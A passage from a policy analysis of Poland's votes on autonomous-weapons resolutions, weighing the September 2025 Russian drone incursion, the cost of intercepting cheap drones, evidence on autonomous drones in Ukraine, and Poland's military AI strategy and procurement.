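Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) observes that many of the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained had invested heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons. That is true of some of them, and such investment no doubt influences how defence ministries think. But it does not fully explain Poland's vote, because the United States, the United Kingdom and France also invest heavily and all three voted in favour that year.

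The remaining explanation is that Poland objected to the prospect of a treaty. It could support a Geneva text as a set of standards and still not want the Assembly to push that text towards treaty negotiations. This would fit PISM's description of 2023 if Poland had come to prefer non-binding standards, and it would explain why Poland accepted two of the operative paragraphs in 2025 but not the whole resolution. It is the most plausible of the four explanations for the 2025 vote, but it rests on elimination, and a government statement could disprove it.

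A treaty was a real possibility by then. Moyes (2025), in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, reports that 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, declared the Geneva draft ready for negotiation in September 2025. The other 18 NATO members did not join the statement. If Poland was one of them, its position was common within the alliance, but its vote in November set it apart from the rest of the EU.

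### Military AI at the Security Council

Polish representatives have spoken more openly about military AI than about autonomous weapons. On 4 April 2025 Krzysztof Szczerski, Poland's ambassador to the UN, told an informal meeting on AI that "states must maintain control over use of force decisions", because AI systems are prone to errors and manipulation. He also said that governments should spare no effort to establish international rules. France, Greece and the Republic of Korea had convened the meeting for members of the Security Council and others. His full text is in the Government of Poland's *Poland participates in the UN Security Council Arria-formula meeting on AI* (2025).

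This is the closest thing on record to a Polish statement on human control, but Szczerski spoke of control by states, while the drafters in Geneva were arguing about control by people. A state that approves a type of drone, trains its crews and limits where they may launch it can claim to control the use of force even if nobody confirms each strike. His phrase could also refer to the decision to go to war.

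He named an Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain as part of a framework for further work. Poland's vote for the 2025 resolution on that subject is consistent with this. A December 2025 vote on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons is also consistent with it, though less clearly. The Assembly demanded that human control and oversight remain in place, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations named the nine opponents, which included France, the United Kingdom and the United States but not Poland.

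President Nawrocki went further than Szczerski. Besides calling for ethical guidelines, he told the Security Council that it could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and in "enforcing standards that limit its use against people", according to PAP. Taken literally, this is a call for limits that would cover a drone that selects soldiers as targets by itself. That is hard to reconcile with Poland's abstention on a non-binding resolution about such weapons.

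The contradiction is less sharp if Nawrocki was thinking of rules that the Council would write, since Poland could then support the aim but dislike pursuing a treaty through Geneva. It is also possible that nobody in Warsaw compared the speech with the voting instructions, which are the responsibility of the government, not the president. PAP added that Poland's position on regulating AI was in line with that of most other European countries and differed from the American one. The vote on military AI supports this. On autonomous weapons, however, Poland differed from every other EU member as well as from the United States.

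## The Russian drones over Poland in September 2025

Eight weeks before Poland abstained on the 2025 resolution in the First Committee, Russian drones flew into its airspace and NATO pilots shot some of them down. It was the first time a NATO member had done so since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in 2022. That night would be an obvious reason for someone in Warsaw to believe that limits on autonomous weapons would hurt Poland, because the military relied on fighter jets to stop very cheap drones.

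### The night of 9–10 September

The Italian news agency LaPresse (2025) reported the timeline that Prime Minister Donald Tusk gave the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, the next morning. He said the army saw the first signs of a massive Russian attack on Ukraine at 22:06. The first drone crossed into Poland at about 23:30 and the last at about 6:30. Tusk counted 19 violations of Polish airspace and warned that the figure was provisional.

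General Maciej Klisz, the armed forces' operational commander, activated all available forces, as the defence minister said in the Polish government's *Deputy Prime Minister W. Kosiniak-Kamysz* (2025). Two F-35 fighters, two F-16 fighters and several helicopters took off. The F-35s were Dutch and had been stationed in Poland since 1 September. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Dutch F-35s shoot down Russian drones over Poland* (2025), German Patriot missile units in Poland went on high alert, and an Italian early-warning aircraft and a NATO tanker supported the fighters.

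Polish and allied radars tracked a dozen or more objects, and the Operational Command decided to neutralise only those that might be a threat, Radio Kraków reported. The military confirmed that three drones had been shot down, the last at 6:45, according to the Polish government's *Poland Moves to Invoke NATO Article 4 After Airspace Violation* (2025). Tusk told the Sejm that a fourth had very probably been shot down, the political news site 300Polityka (2025) reported. He also said there was no reason to claim that Poland was in a state of war. Poland asked its allies for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can request when it feels threatened.

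The number of drones counted rose as people found more wreckage. On 3 March 2026, the second day of the Geneva session on limits to autonomous weapons, Bejda (2026) told members of parliament on behalf of the defence ministry that an investigation into a dozen or more drones, with remains at 24 locations, was still under way. The ministry's detailed analysis was secret. Two weeks later, European Pravda's *Poland awaits findings on drones that entered country in September 2025* (2026) reported that investigators were waiting for expert opinions, expected by 15 April, on how many drones had entered and how many carried explosives.

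Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026), published on 6 October, gave a final count of over 30 drones, which came down in 27 places across five provinces. Pilots therefore shot down roughly one in ten. One drone got as far as Mniszków, 300 kilometres from the Belarusian border. Military prosecutors in Lublin had already closed the case because they could not identify who had ordered and directed the attack.

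The drones were Gerberas, cheap Russian decoys that resemble a larger attack drone and are meant to overload air defences. A day after the incident, prosecutors said that none of the drones they had recovered in the Lublin region carried explosives, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025). The later investigation found that most of the drones were unarmed. The payloads, if any, of the drones that NATO shot down remain secret.

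The worst damage to a building was to a house in the village of Wyryki, which was hit by a stray missile fired by the defenders. At the UN Security Council on 12 September, Marcin Bosacki, a secretary of state at the foreign ministry, said the drones had "tried to target Polish homes" and gave this house as an example (Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Poland participates in the UN Security Council meeting*, 2025). In *Testing the Threshold*, a paper for the Dutch institute Clingendael, van den Berg and Stijnman (2025) thought a Polish F-16 might have fired the missile, but Rzeczpospolita later attributed it to a Dutch F-35. Prosecutors found that the pilot had acted within his powers, and the public will not learn whether the pilot or the equipment failed. Two more missiles missed their targets and hit a field in Choiny and a patch of forest in Krzywowierzba-Kolonia.

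### Test or error

Polish officials said from the start that the incursion was deliberate. In *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*, the foreign minister, Sikorski (2025), said the Polish and NATO air forces had assessed that the drones did not veer off course. Bosacki argued at the Security Council that one or two intrusions might be a malfunction, but not 19 within seven hours. He also read out a joint statement on behalf of 48 countries, including the United States, that condemned the incursions as a flagrant violation of international law (buildingtrust.si, *Joint statement by 48 countries and the EU Delegation*).

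Russia's representative replied that the drones used against Ukraine that night had a range of no more than 700 kilometres and could not have reached Poland. He pointed out that the Poles had found no warheads and offered talks with the Polish defence ministry. But Belarus's chief of the general staff said that electronic jamming had sent drones off course over Belarus, and that his forces had shot some down and warned Poland and Lithuania about the rest. This undermines the Russian argument, since drones that strayed over Belarus towards Poland had the range. DiCarlo (2025), in *At Security Council, USG DiCarlo tells drone incursions into Poland underscore risk*, told the Council that the UN could not verify claims about the incident.

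Bosacki's argument from the number of drones is weaker than it seems. Nineteen independent failures in one night would be very unlikely, but jamming along one route could push many drones off course together. The other evidence is stronger, though not conclusive. Prosecutors traced the launches to mobile platforms in three Russian border regions and in occupied Ukraine, and found that several drones had crossed Belarus. Some contained SIM cards from Polish phone operators, which suggests that somebody expected them to fly within range of Polish networks. However, two months before the incursion, a Ukrainian website had reported finding Polish and Lithuanian cards in Russian equipment.

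The official explanation of the drones' purpose is in the secret part of the investigation file. According to Rzeczpospolita, investigators lean towards the view that Russia sent them to test Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. Neither purpose would require the drones to carry warheads.

### What it costs to stop a cheap drone

Only rough prices are available. In *Dutch F-35s Down Russian $10K Drones*, Kohanets puts a Gerbera drone at about $10,000 and the AIM-9X, a short-range air-to-air missile, at about $2.8 million, or 280 times as much. Kohanets repeated a report by the outlet Clash Report that the Dutch had fired this missile. But Janes, a defence publisher, wrote that the weapon was not known and that F-35s also carry a cannon and a longer-range missile.

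The cost gap is so large that the exact price hardly matters. A raid of 300 Gerberas would cost the attacker about $3 million. The table shows the cost of shooting them all down under different assumptions.

| Weapon and accuracy | Cost of stopping 300 drones | Compared with the attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| One $2.8 million missile per drone | $840 million | 280 times |
| Two such missiles per drone, because half miss | $1.68 billion | 560 times |
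| One missile per drone at a tenth of the price | $84 million | 28 times |
| $10,000 for each drone destroyed, misses included | $3 million | Equal |

The assumption that half the missiles miss is plausible. If missiles made all three confirmed kills in September, pilots fired at least six, since three others are known to have come down elsewhere. To break even, a defender whose cheap interceptors hit half the time could pay no more than $5,000 for each.

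Comparing the missile's price with the drone's makes the defender's position look worse than it is, because it leaves out the damage avoided. An armed drone that hits a power station can easily do more than $2.8 million of damage, the price of the missile. Decoys look like armed drones, though. If one drone in ten carries a warhead and the crew can't tell which, firing the missile pays off only when an armed drone would do more than $28 million of damage. This calculation ignores deaths, and no government would let a drone fly into a block of flats to save a missile. But it explains why a country might reasonably let most decoys fall into fields, and why it would want something much cheaper than a fighter jet for the rest.

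### Why defenders want automation, and where people still decide

Cheap defences usually have a short range. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres a minute, so the crew of a gun that reaches three kilometres has about a minute to find, identify and follow the drone, aim and fire. Computers have to do some of this work. In September 2026 Poland completed successful tests of a 35 mm shell that destroys drones with a cloud of fragments, without needing a direct hit, according to Spider's Web's *Polska ma nową broń na drony. Nie musi trafić, by go zniszczyć* (2026). The shell has to burst at the right point in the drone's path, which no gunner could time by hand.

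A person can still decide whether to fire, however, while a machine does the aiming. In September 2025, commanders judged which objects were dangerous, the operational commander decided that aircraft should fire, and pilots launched the missiles. They had time to do this because thirty drones came in seven hours, an average of one every 14 minutes. Three hundred in the same period would mean one every 84 seconds, and an attacker could send them much closer together. If drones arrive fast enough, a crew that must approve every shot separately will let some through.

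The same night also shows what a person needs to check before firing. At least four allied jets and several helicopters were flying among the drones, and an automatic gun would have had to tell them apart. There were also villages below. A missile that misses a decoy can do more harm than the decoy, and deciding not to fire requires somebody to consider where the missile might land. The pilot over Wyryki could presumably do this, and the house still lost its roof. Human control did not prevent that damage, but it did simplify the legal question, because prosecutors could examine whether the commander had grounds to order the shooting and whether the pilot had exceeded his powers.

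An officer could set the conditions under which a gun fires automatically, without approving each shot or leaving everything to the machine. For example, the officer could allow it to fire for an hour, only at small, slow objects, over a strip of forest where the air force has agreed not to fly. Delegates in Geneva were discussing limits of this kind, although it was still undecided how far the final text would apply to air defences.

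### What Poland has bought and what has arrived

The first help came from Poland's allies through NATO's Eastern Sentry, an operation launched on 12 September 2025 to strengthen air and ground defences along the whole eastern flank, including with anti-drone technology. Two weeks after the incident, Tomasz Pawłuszko, a political scientist at Opole University, said in an interview that Poland had "far too few anti-drone measures" (Łukasiewicz – ITECH, *Commentary by our expert in the Rzeczpospolita*, 2025).

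Poland's own answer is SAN, a system that combines several weapons because no single one is both cheap and effective against every drone. Poland signed the contract with the Norwegian company Kongsberg on 30 January 2026. InternetUA's *Польща відклала постачання систем ППО San для боротьби з російськими дронами* (2026) lists the parts:

- 35 mm and 30 mm guns;
- APKWS guided rockets;
- Merops drones, which intercept other drones;
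- turrets with 12.7 mm machine guns;
- jamming equipment.

All of these already existed, and Poland was going to import 300 South Korean vehicles to carry them, so delivery was supposed to be possible within a year. Only Skyview, the software that joins the sensors and weapons into one network, was new. In November 2026 the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in *Навіть готові компоненти не допомогли* that the first systems would arrive in 2027 instead of by the end of 2026, probably because Skyview was not ready. The defence ministry said deliveries would start in 2027 but did not name a month or quarter.

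That delay directly affects autonomy because, unlike a single gun, a network that matches six weapons to 50 drones cannot work without Skyview. It is unclear how much of the firing decision SAN's crew will make. Software that only recommends a weapon may use the same radars, guns and network as software that fires it, so a list of parts shows very little about how much human control remains.

In 2024 Poland also ordered four aerostats, tethered balloons that carry radar to spot low-flying drones, and expected them in 2026. They will arrive at least two years late, according to Niezalezna.pl's *Systemy antydronowe dla Polski opóźnione. Dotrą dopiero za dwa lata* (2026). The SKYctrl anti-drone sets that the army bought in 2022 to protect bases and infrastructure are not keeping up with the war, according to Spider's Web's *Polski system antydronowy ma problem. Kupiony sprzęt nie nadąża za wojną*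 (2026).

Pilica+, a short-range system, has done better. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska ma coraz więcej środków do zwalczania dronów* (2026) reported in August that the army had received more Pilica+ launchers, which can hit a drone 25 kilometres away. A battery has two of these launchers and six units armed with twin-barrelled 23 mm guns. Pilica+ is one layer of a planned shield that also includes Patriot, Narew, Poprad and Piorun missiles, according to Spider's Web's *To one mają zatrzymać rakiety i drony nad Polską* (2026).

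By late 2026, Poland had more launchers than on the night of the incursion, as well as allied reinforcements under Eastern Sentry. It did not yet have SAN, the system it had ordered specifically to deal with large numbers of cheap drones.

### The foreign minister's assessment of 26 February 2026

Four days before the Geneva session opened, Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski told parliament that the threat to Poland's sovereignty and security came only from the East, and that the Kremlin "will keep testing our boundaries" (Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Polish foreign policy tasks in 2026*, 2026). He wanted an army able to deter Vladimir Putin for good by the end of the decade.

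Sikorski treated the drones as part of a wider campaign of sabotage, arson and cyberattacks, and put the number of cyberattacks at two to four thousand a day. Just after the incursion, he said, a disinformation campaign blaming Ukraine and NATO reached eight million Polish internet users within a day. He also cited the German defence minister, who did not rule out that Russia could be ready to attack a NATO country that year.

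In the speech, Sikorski was less confident about the United States than Polish foreign ministers usually are. He called it Poland's most important military partner but said that Europe was no longer a main focus of American policy and that the current administration saw Russia mainly as a regional threat. He mentioned a survey in which 54% of Poles said the United States was not a credible ally. A country that doubts its main ally will come to its aid has more reason to want weapons that need few soldiers, though Sikorski did not draw that conclusion.

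Sikorski asked for money. Poland planned to spend 4.8% of its GDP on defence in 2026, about $55 billion, with more than half of it for new equipment. About €44 billion more was to come from SAFE, an EU programme of cheap loans for arms. Among other things, the loans would pay for drones, anti-drone systems and parts of the fortifications on the eastern border. Sikorski told parliament that the army would receive its first SAN batteries by the end of the year. He said that if Poland turned down SAFE and failed to shoot down drones in another Russian attack the following year, those who had voted against the loans would share the responsibility. The later delay to SAN makes his argument harder to defend, because the software was late even though the contract was in place.

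### Whether officials link the drones to the Geneva talks

Sikorski did not mention autonomous weapons or the Geneva talks in the speech, nor did Bosacki at the Security Council or Bejda in his reply to members of parliament. Another official may have linked the drones to Poland's position on LAWS, but on this evidence the link is an inference rather than the government's stated reasoning.

The incursion may have made Poland more wary of limits on autonomous weapons. A country that expects hundreds of cheap drones will want defences that react quickly, and it may fear that rules on human control would slow them down. But such limits would not have banned the drones that crossed the border in September, because those were unarmed decoys. Sikorski's only general remark about artificial intelligence in his conclusion also favoured regulation. He said that new technologies, including AI, raised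 serious concerns and "need proper regulation and safeguards".

The timing is even stronger evidence against explaining Poland's votes by this incident. Poland had already abstained in 2024, nine months before the drones came. The Baltic states and Romania, which face much the same danger from Russia, switched from abstaining to voting in favour in November 2025, two months after the incident.

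## Autonomous drones in Ukraine and Poland's own weapons programmes

The war in Ukraine gives Poland a stronger reason to be wary of limits than the drone incursion of September 2025 does. Both armies have added software to attack drones to help them hit targets despite jamming, and a country that fears a Russian attack will want the same. But a person still chooses the target for most of these drones, and the delegates in Geneva were drafting limits for weapons that select targets on their own.

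### Why software took over the end of the flight

The pilot of a small attack drone steers by video sent from the drone over a radio link. Armies place jammers around what they want to protect, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. The pilot therefore tends to lose the video in the last seconds, when steering matters most.

According to War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, both sides first turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and are unaffected by radio jamming. By October 2025 engineers were already working on ways to defeat the cable, and the next step was software that finds and strikes targets with little human help.

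A shortage of pilots creates the same pressure. Schmidt and a co-author (2025) argued that a unit's power now depends on how many skilled operators it has and how many drones it can deploy. They credited Ukrainian drones with 90% of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles and 80% of Russian casualties. Schmidt invests in companies that supply drones to Ukraine. The percentages cover drones of every kind, so they are not evidence that autonomy makes drones more effective.

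Long-range attacks are another reason to make drones autonomous. A drone far behind the front needs satellites or a chain of relays to stay connected to its operator. In *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russian long-range weapons, the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian outlet AIN (2026) point out that without such a link it can attack only fixed objects at known coordinates. A drone that finds targets on its own could also attack moving ones, and Molfar thinks Russia is deliberately working towards full autonomy for this reason.

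Public debate tends to run together three arrangements that differ in who picks the target:

- **Target following:** a person picks the target, and software steers the drone into it even if the link fails.
- **Target suggestion:** software finds possible targets, and a person approves or rejects each attack.
- **Target selection:** software finds, picks and attacks a target without anyone's approval.

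In Radziejowska's terms, a person is "in the loop" for both following and suggestion. Only target selection clearly falls within the draft definition of a LAWS.

### Drones that follow a chosen target

Target following is the only arrangement either army has used on a large scale. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reported in August 2026 that machine vision had so far worked at scale only by locking onto a target after an operator chose it.

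The best-known figures on the effect of autonomous navigation come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She found that it raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80% (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). At those rates, a crew needs on average five to ten drones per hit without the software and fewer than one and a half with it, so each hit would cost less even if the software tripled the price of a drone.

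The size of the improvement is doubtful. Breaking Defense also described it as "three- or four-fold", but the two ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. Bondar used to advise the Ukrainian government, and her figures presumably come from Ukrainian units and manufacturers, who have an interest in good results. The comparison is fair only if crews flew both kinds of drone against similar targets in similar jamming, which is hard to arrange in a war. Still, a large improvement is plausible, because the software removes the main cause of failure.

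These percentages measure how often a drone reaches its target, not how often software would pick the right target on its own.

Guided drones were also rare at first. *Kateryna Bondar*, a web profile from PrometheusRoot, gives her count of about 10,000 AI-enabled drones among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine fielded in a year, or one in 200. That figure is second-hand, and the share has probably grown since. A press report reposted as *Ukranian Drones* said drones with autonomous features were in daily combat use during 2025. One model, the Bumblebee, had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring, but this number comes from a manufacturer's pamphlet and doesn't show how many flights hit their targets. In one attack, a Bumblebee struck the outer wall of a warehouse that piloted drones had missed, but it was unclear whether any soldiers were hurt.

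The highest claimed success rate is for interceptor drones, which hunt other drones. In August 2026 UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* put it at up to 95% with AI assistance and credited interceptors with nearly 30% of aerial kills. UNITED24 has links to the Ukrainian government, and "up to 95%" is a best case rather than an average. An interceptor that picks the wrong target over an empty field also endangers civilians much less than an attack drone that does so in a town.

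### Drones that wait for approval

The evidence on target suggestion is thinner, partly because it overlaps with target following. A speaker at an event published as CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* named target recognition as one of the two main functions AI adds to small drones. The software helps the operator recognise an object and lock onto it, and the drone then handles the remaining steps. Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, concluded that such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets by themselves.

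No separate hit rate is known for this arrangement. It would be even more useful to know how often operators reject the software's suggestions, because an operator who approves them all adds very little.

Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in Molfar's study, noted that the operator makes the final decision but sees only the targets that the system has already filtered. People also tend to trust a machine's recommendation over their own judgement. The faster the software makes recommendations, the fewer the operator can check properly, and in the extreme case the operator just presses a button. According to the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, control also depends on the operator's training, the screen layout, the difficulty of the task and the time available.

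Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, went further and told UNITED24 that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument". He argued that operators almost always come under pressure to defer to the software, and that an operator who rightly disagrees with it changes nothing in the end. The first claim fits the research, but the second is wrong, or at least badly overstated, because an operator who stops an attack on a family car can save the people inside.

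According to UNITED24, the Ukrainian defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception. But the same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework on AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if these are working rules for particular equipment, but they would then be a weaker safeguard than they sound.

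### Attacks without a human decision

In March 2025 GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reported Bondar's view that "killer robots" had not yet been deployed on the Ukrainian battlefield. Two accounts published in the summer of 2026 challenged this view.

In the earlier incident, a Ukrainian test that New Scientist revealed, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in mid-2024 to attack whatever they found. "There is no connection to the drone at all," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone engineer who described the test. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

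UNITED24 called Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that soldiers have died in this way. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) added "if confirmed", and the German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) treated the story as a weapons manufacturer's claim. They were right to be careful, because Kokhanovskyy thinks Ukraine should relax its rules on autonomy and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step, as Small Wars Journal reported in a separate article. The test may well have happened as he described it, but one flight of ten drones cannot establish a success rate.

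The evidence for the Russian case is better. On 6 July 2026 a drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe nobody was steering it. According to Meduza, it flew in a group of about six drones, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Experts found images of the terrain on board, along with code that showed what kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

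The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that New York Times journalists saw the wreckage of two drones of this type, and that Nvidia confirmed the photographed computers were its product. But the Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence that Russia is using such drones is therefore strong, while the account of this particular drone depends more on Ukrainian investigators. Bondar, who had seen no such weapons in March 2025, called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

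According to The Insider, operators had sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where its software picked the final target, reportedly a propane tank. The drone never reached the tank because it failed to get around a building. Some reports suggested that it was more independent than this. Ruberry (2026) used the title *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and Dubow (2026) wrote in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that it had determined targets on its own.

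This mixture of human and machine choice made the definition hard to agree on in March. Russia could argue that its planners had selected the petrol station as the target, so the drone was not a LAWS. Pakistan had warned the other delegations of such arguments. The operators' decision to send armed drones at a petrol station in a city raises a separate legal question that no rule about software would settle.

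Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same type of computer in a new Russian cruise missile. This is weaker evidence, because the computer can also be used to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, as some cruise missiles did in the 1980s. Molfar describes Russian drones and missiles that navigate without satellites and keep following a target after losing contact. Its source for weapons that do search for their own targets is Ukrainian intelligence, which has an obvious interest in the matter.

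Ukraine is doing similar work. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that the armed forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza. By late August nobody had reported any deaths from these systems. The tests are hard to reconcile with the ministry's ban on fully autonomous operation, unless the ban exempts trials. They also undermine Molfar's contrast between Russia and a "civilised world" that keeps a human in the loop.

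Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, told Reuters in November that autonomous weapons were no longer science fiction and cited media reports of their first uses in Ukraine, according to InternetUA. The public evidence for lethal use still consists mainly of the Bakhmut test and the Zaporizhzhia strike.

### The defence ministry's strategy to 2039

Poland set out its plans for military AI before either incident became public, in the Ministry of National Defence's *Resortowa strategia sztucznej inteligencji do roku 2039* (August 2024). The strategy comes closer than any other Polish document to an official view of autonomous weapons, although it is a plan for the ministry and not a negotiating position.

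The ministry wants such weapons. By 2039 it expects autonomous combat systems that can operate "without direct human involvement" or support people with recommendations. They would carry out reconnaissance and other offensive and defensive missions more precisely and without risking soldiers' lives. The ministry also expects AI to help drones and robots navigate and choose targets, and it wants to invest in technology that works when communications fail or come under attack. Both armies in Ukraine have learned from jamming that they need such technology.

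The ministry also lists the risks of autonomous weapons. The first is that people could lose control of them, for example because of jamming or an enemy's attempt to take them over. The strategy also gives jamming as a reason to want autonomy. The ministry also mentions an arms race, the delegation of broad powers to machines that cannot make moral judgements, and laws that arrive too late and leave gaps in responsibility. It considers it essential to develop regulations, principles and control mechanisms to reduce these risks.

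The ministry's strategy contains no rule that a person must approve each strike. The ministry promises that the armed forces will always use AI in line with humanitarian law and that the chain of command will be accountable for decisions. It also writes that military operations require human judgement and responsibility for the consequences, and that teams of people and machines will be the default way of introducing AI. Under these commitments, a commander who launched a drone into a defined area and accepted responsibility for the result could claim to have exercised human judgement.

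The ministry does not say whether AI should be allowed to decide to use force against a target, calling this a legal and ethical matter under separate consideration. Elsewhere it says new rules may be needed, for example on delegating command functions to AI.

A doctoral student at Poland's War Studies University criticised this gap in *Między innowacją a kontrolą* (2025). The article calls the strategy sound but finds that Poland lacks the rules needed to turn human control into practical requirements. It recommends binding national rules and a legally binding international definition of meaningful human control. According to Bejda (2025), the ministry had adopted a plan for implementing AI in March 2025, but his summary for parliament mentions no rule on approving strikes.

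The strategy also contains some evidence that Poland is open to international limits. In one footnote, the ministry lists the UN's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons among initiatives to establish generally accepted standards. In another, it commits to taking account of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States promoted. But within weeks of the strategy's publication in November 2024, Poland abstained in the General Assembly on the successor to the 2023 resolution. The footnotes are compatible with the abstention if Poland wanted standards without a treaty.

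In the chapter on arms control, the ministry says it wants to stop sensitive technology from spreading, especially to non-state groups, and to restrict access to "military-class" AI. Those measures would restrict other parties' access without limiting what the Polish army may do. They may have little effect on Russia, since Nvidia told the New York Times that the computer found in Zaporizhzhia is widely available from resellers and that it cannot track each one.

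### The AI centre, the drones and the ground robots

The strategy includes no budget for any of this. Its first visible result was an AI implementation centre, which Defence Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz announced on 3 March 2025. He placed it in the cyber command under General Karol Molenda, 300Polityka reported. The centre's remit includes autonomous combat systems, intelligence analysis, decision support and logistics, according to DailyMare's *Polish armed forces invest in artificial intelligence. AI implementation center established*.

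So far the centre's work has been much less dramatic than that remit. By April 2026 it had completed five pilot projects, mostly in cybersecurity and battlefield awareness, according to WBJ's *Military in Poland developing command and cyber defense systems* (2026). In Defence24's *From strategy to practical use. How Polish Armed Forces introduce AI*, a general from the General Staff described AI that analyses satellite images and assesses threats because soldiers have no time to do so. The strategy names decision support, military mobility, logistics, reconnaissance and responses to hostile acts short of war as examples of research priorities, but not attack drones.

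This fits the hypothesis in the Polish article *Wyzwanie sztucznej inteligencji w siłach zbrojnych* (2025) that military AI will matter more in the short term for tasks such as logistics and analysing reconnaissance data than for autonomous weapons. The article predates the 2026 reports, but those reports concern a handful of drones in a war that uses millions, so they hardly refute it.

One Polish project could eventually bring these tasks closer to the decision to fire. Bejda told parliament in July 2025 that the ministry planned to connect its combat platforms on the "sensor-to-shooter" principle, so that whatever detects a target quickly passes the data to whatever can attack it. The ministry already had a system that automatically receives and analyses drone data and displays it on a map. Such a network can leave every decision to a person or remove people entirely, and Bejda did not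 say where in the chain a person has to approve an attack.

Poland's best-known attack drone is the Warmate, a loitering munition made by WB Group. *Loitering Munitions in Light of International Humanitarian Law* (Kolasa, 2025) lists it among the loitering munitions widely used in current conflicts. Kolasa, a law student in Łódź, does not suggest that the Warmate picks its own targets, but he worries that more autonomy would make such weapons less predictable, since the user may not know the precise target, time or place of the attack. He wants a binding treaty that bans fully autonomous and unpredictable algorithms and strictly regulates weapons in which software advises an operator, which is close to the two-tier approach.

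Neither the strategy nor Bejda's reply of July 2025 gives the number of Warmates, the size of the army's drone units or the money set aside for them. Such figures would show how much Poland relies on attack drones, but not on autonomous ones, because only munitions that choose targets without an operator might count as LAWS.

People use the word "autonomous" loosely for the ground robots of the Łukasiewicz network, a group of state research institutes. Poland Insight's *Poland’s Łukasiewicz–PIAP Pushes Ahead With Autonomous Combat Robots* describes the four-tonne HUNTeR, which the network's PIAP institute made and exhibited in 2025 with a heavy machine gun. An operator drives it remotely. Its sensors allow "automatic tracking and engagement" of targets in the air and on the ground, which could mean that the gun fires by itself or only that it aims by itself once the operator has picked a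 target. HUNTeR could count as a LAWS only if the gun fires by itself.

PIAP had tested a remote weapon station on a firing range but was still hoping for orders. The network has also published a study arguing that autonomous systems will increasingly dominate the battlefield and replace soldiers, and that Poland must build them cheaply, in large numbers and at home because the war destroys so much equipment. The point about losses is well founded, but the forecast deserves more caution because the network makes and sells robots.

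### Does Ukraine's experience count against limits?

The autonomy that has succeeded in Ukraine is target following, whereas the talks in Geneva were about target selection. If the definition leaves out weapons whose target a person has selected, as France and the United States wanted, the limits would not apply to guided drones, and Poland could buy as many as it liked. The 70–80% hit rate achieved with target following is therefore not a reason for Poland to oppose the limits.

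There is very little evidence that target selection works well. The drones near Bakhmut had instructions to attack everything they found, an order that a lawful army can give only where it expects no civilians. The drone in Zaporizhzhia missed its target and killed three people. Molfar argues that even if the software were wrong a quarter of the time, the number of cheap drones would make up for it. That may be true for an attacker who counts only the targets destroyed. An army that takes humanitarian law seriously also has to consider whether the 250 drones that would make a mistake in every 1,000 launched would hit a field or a bus.

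A more persuasive argument is that if Poland gave up autonomous target selection now and Russia did not, Polish crews might one day depend on radio links that Russian drones no longer needed. A treaty can last for decades, and the software may improve considerably within a few years. According to Molfar, the step from suggesting targets to selecting them is no longer a technical problem, because existing equipment can do without the operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely.

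That is a good reason to reject a total ban but a weaker one to reject the restrictions in the March draft. An army could limit the area, the time and the types of target and still send out a drone that, after losing its link, hunts armoured vehicles along ten kilometres of front for half an hour. The restrictions would hamper long-range drones more, because they search a large region for moving vehicles, and autonomy is hardest to replace for that task. Any military interest Poland has in avoiding limits is probably strongest there.

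Ukraine's example also supports the opposite conclusion. Its army needs these weapons more urgently than Poland's does, yet its defence ministry still requires a person to verify targets. The tests in Crimea and manufacturers such as Kokhanovskyy are putting pressure on the rule, so it may not last. But people chose the targets for the drones that produced the improvement Bondar reported.

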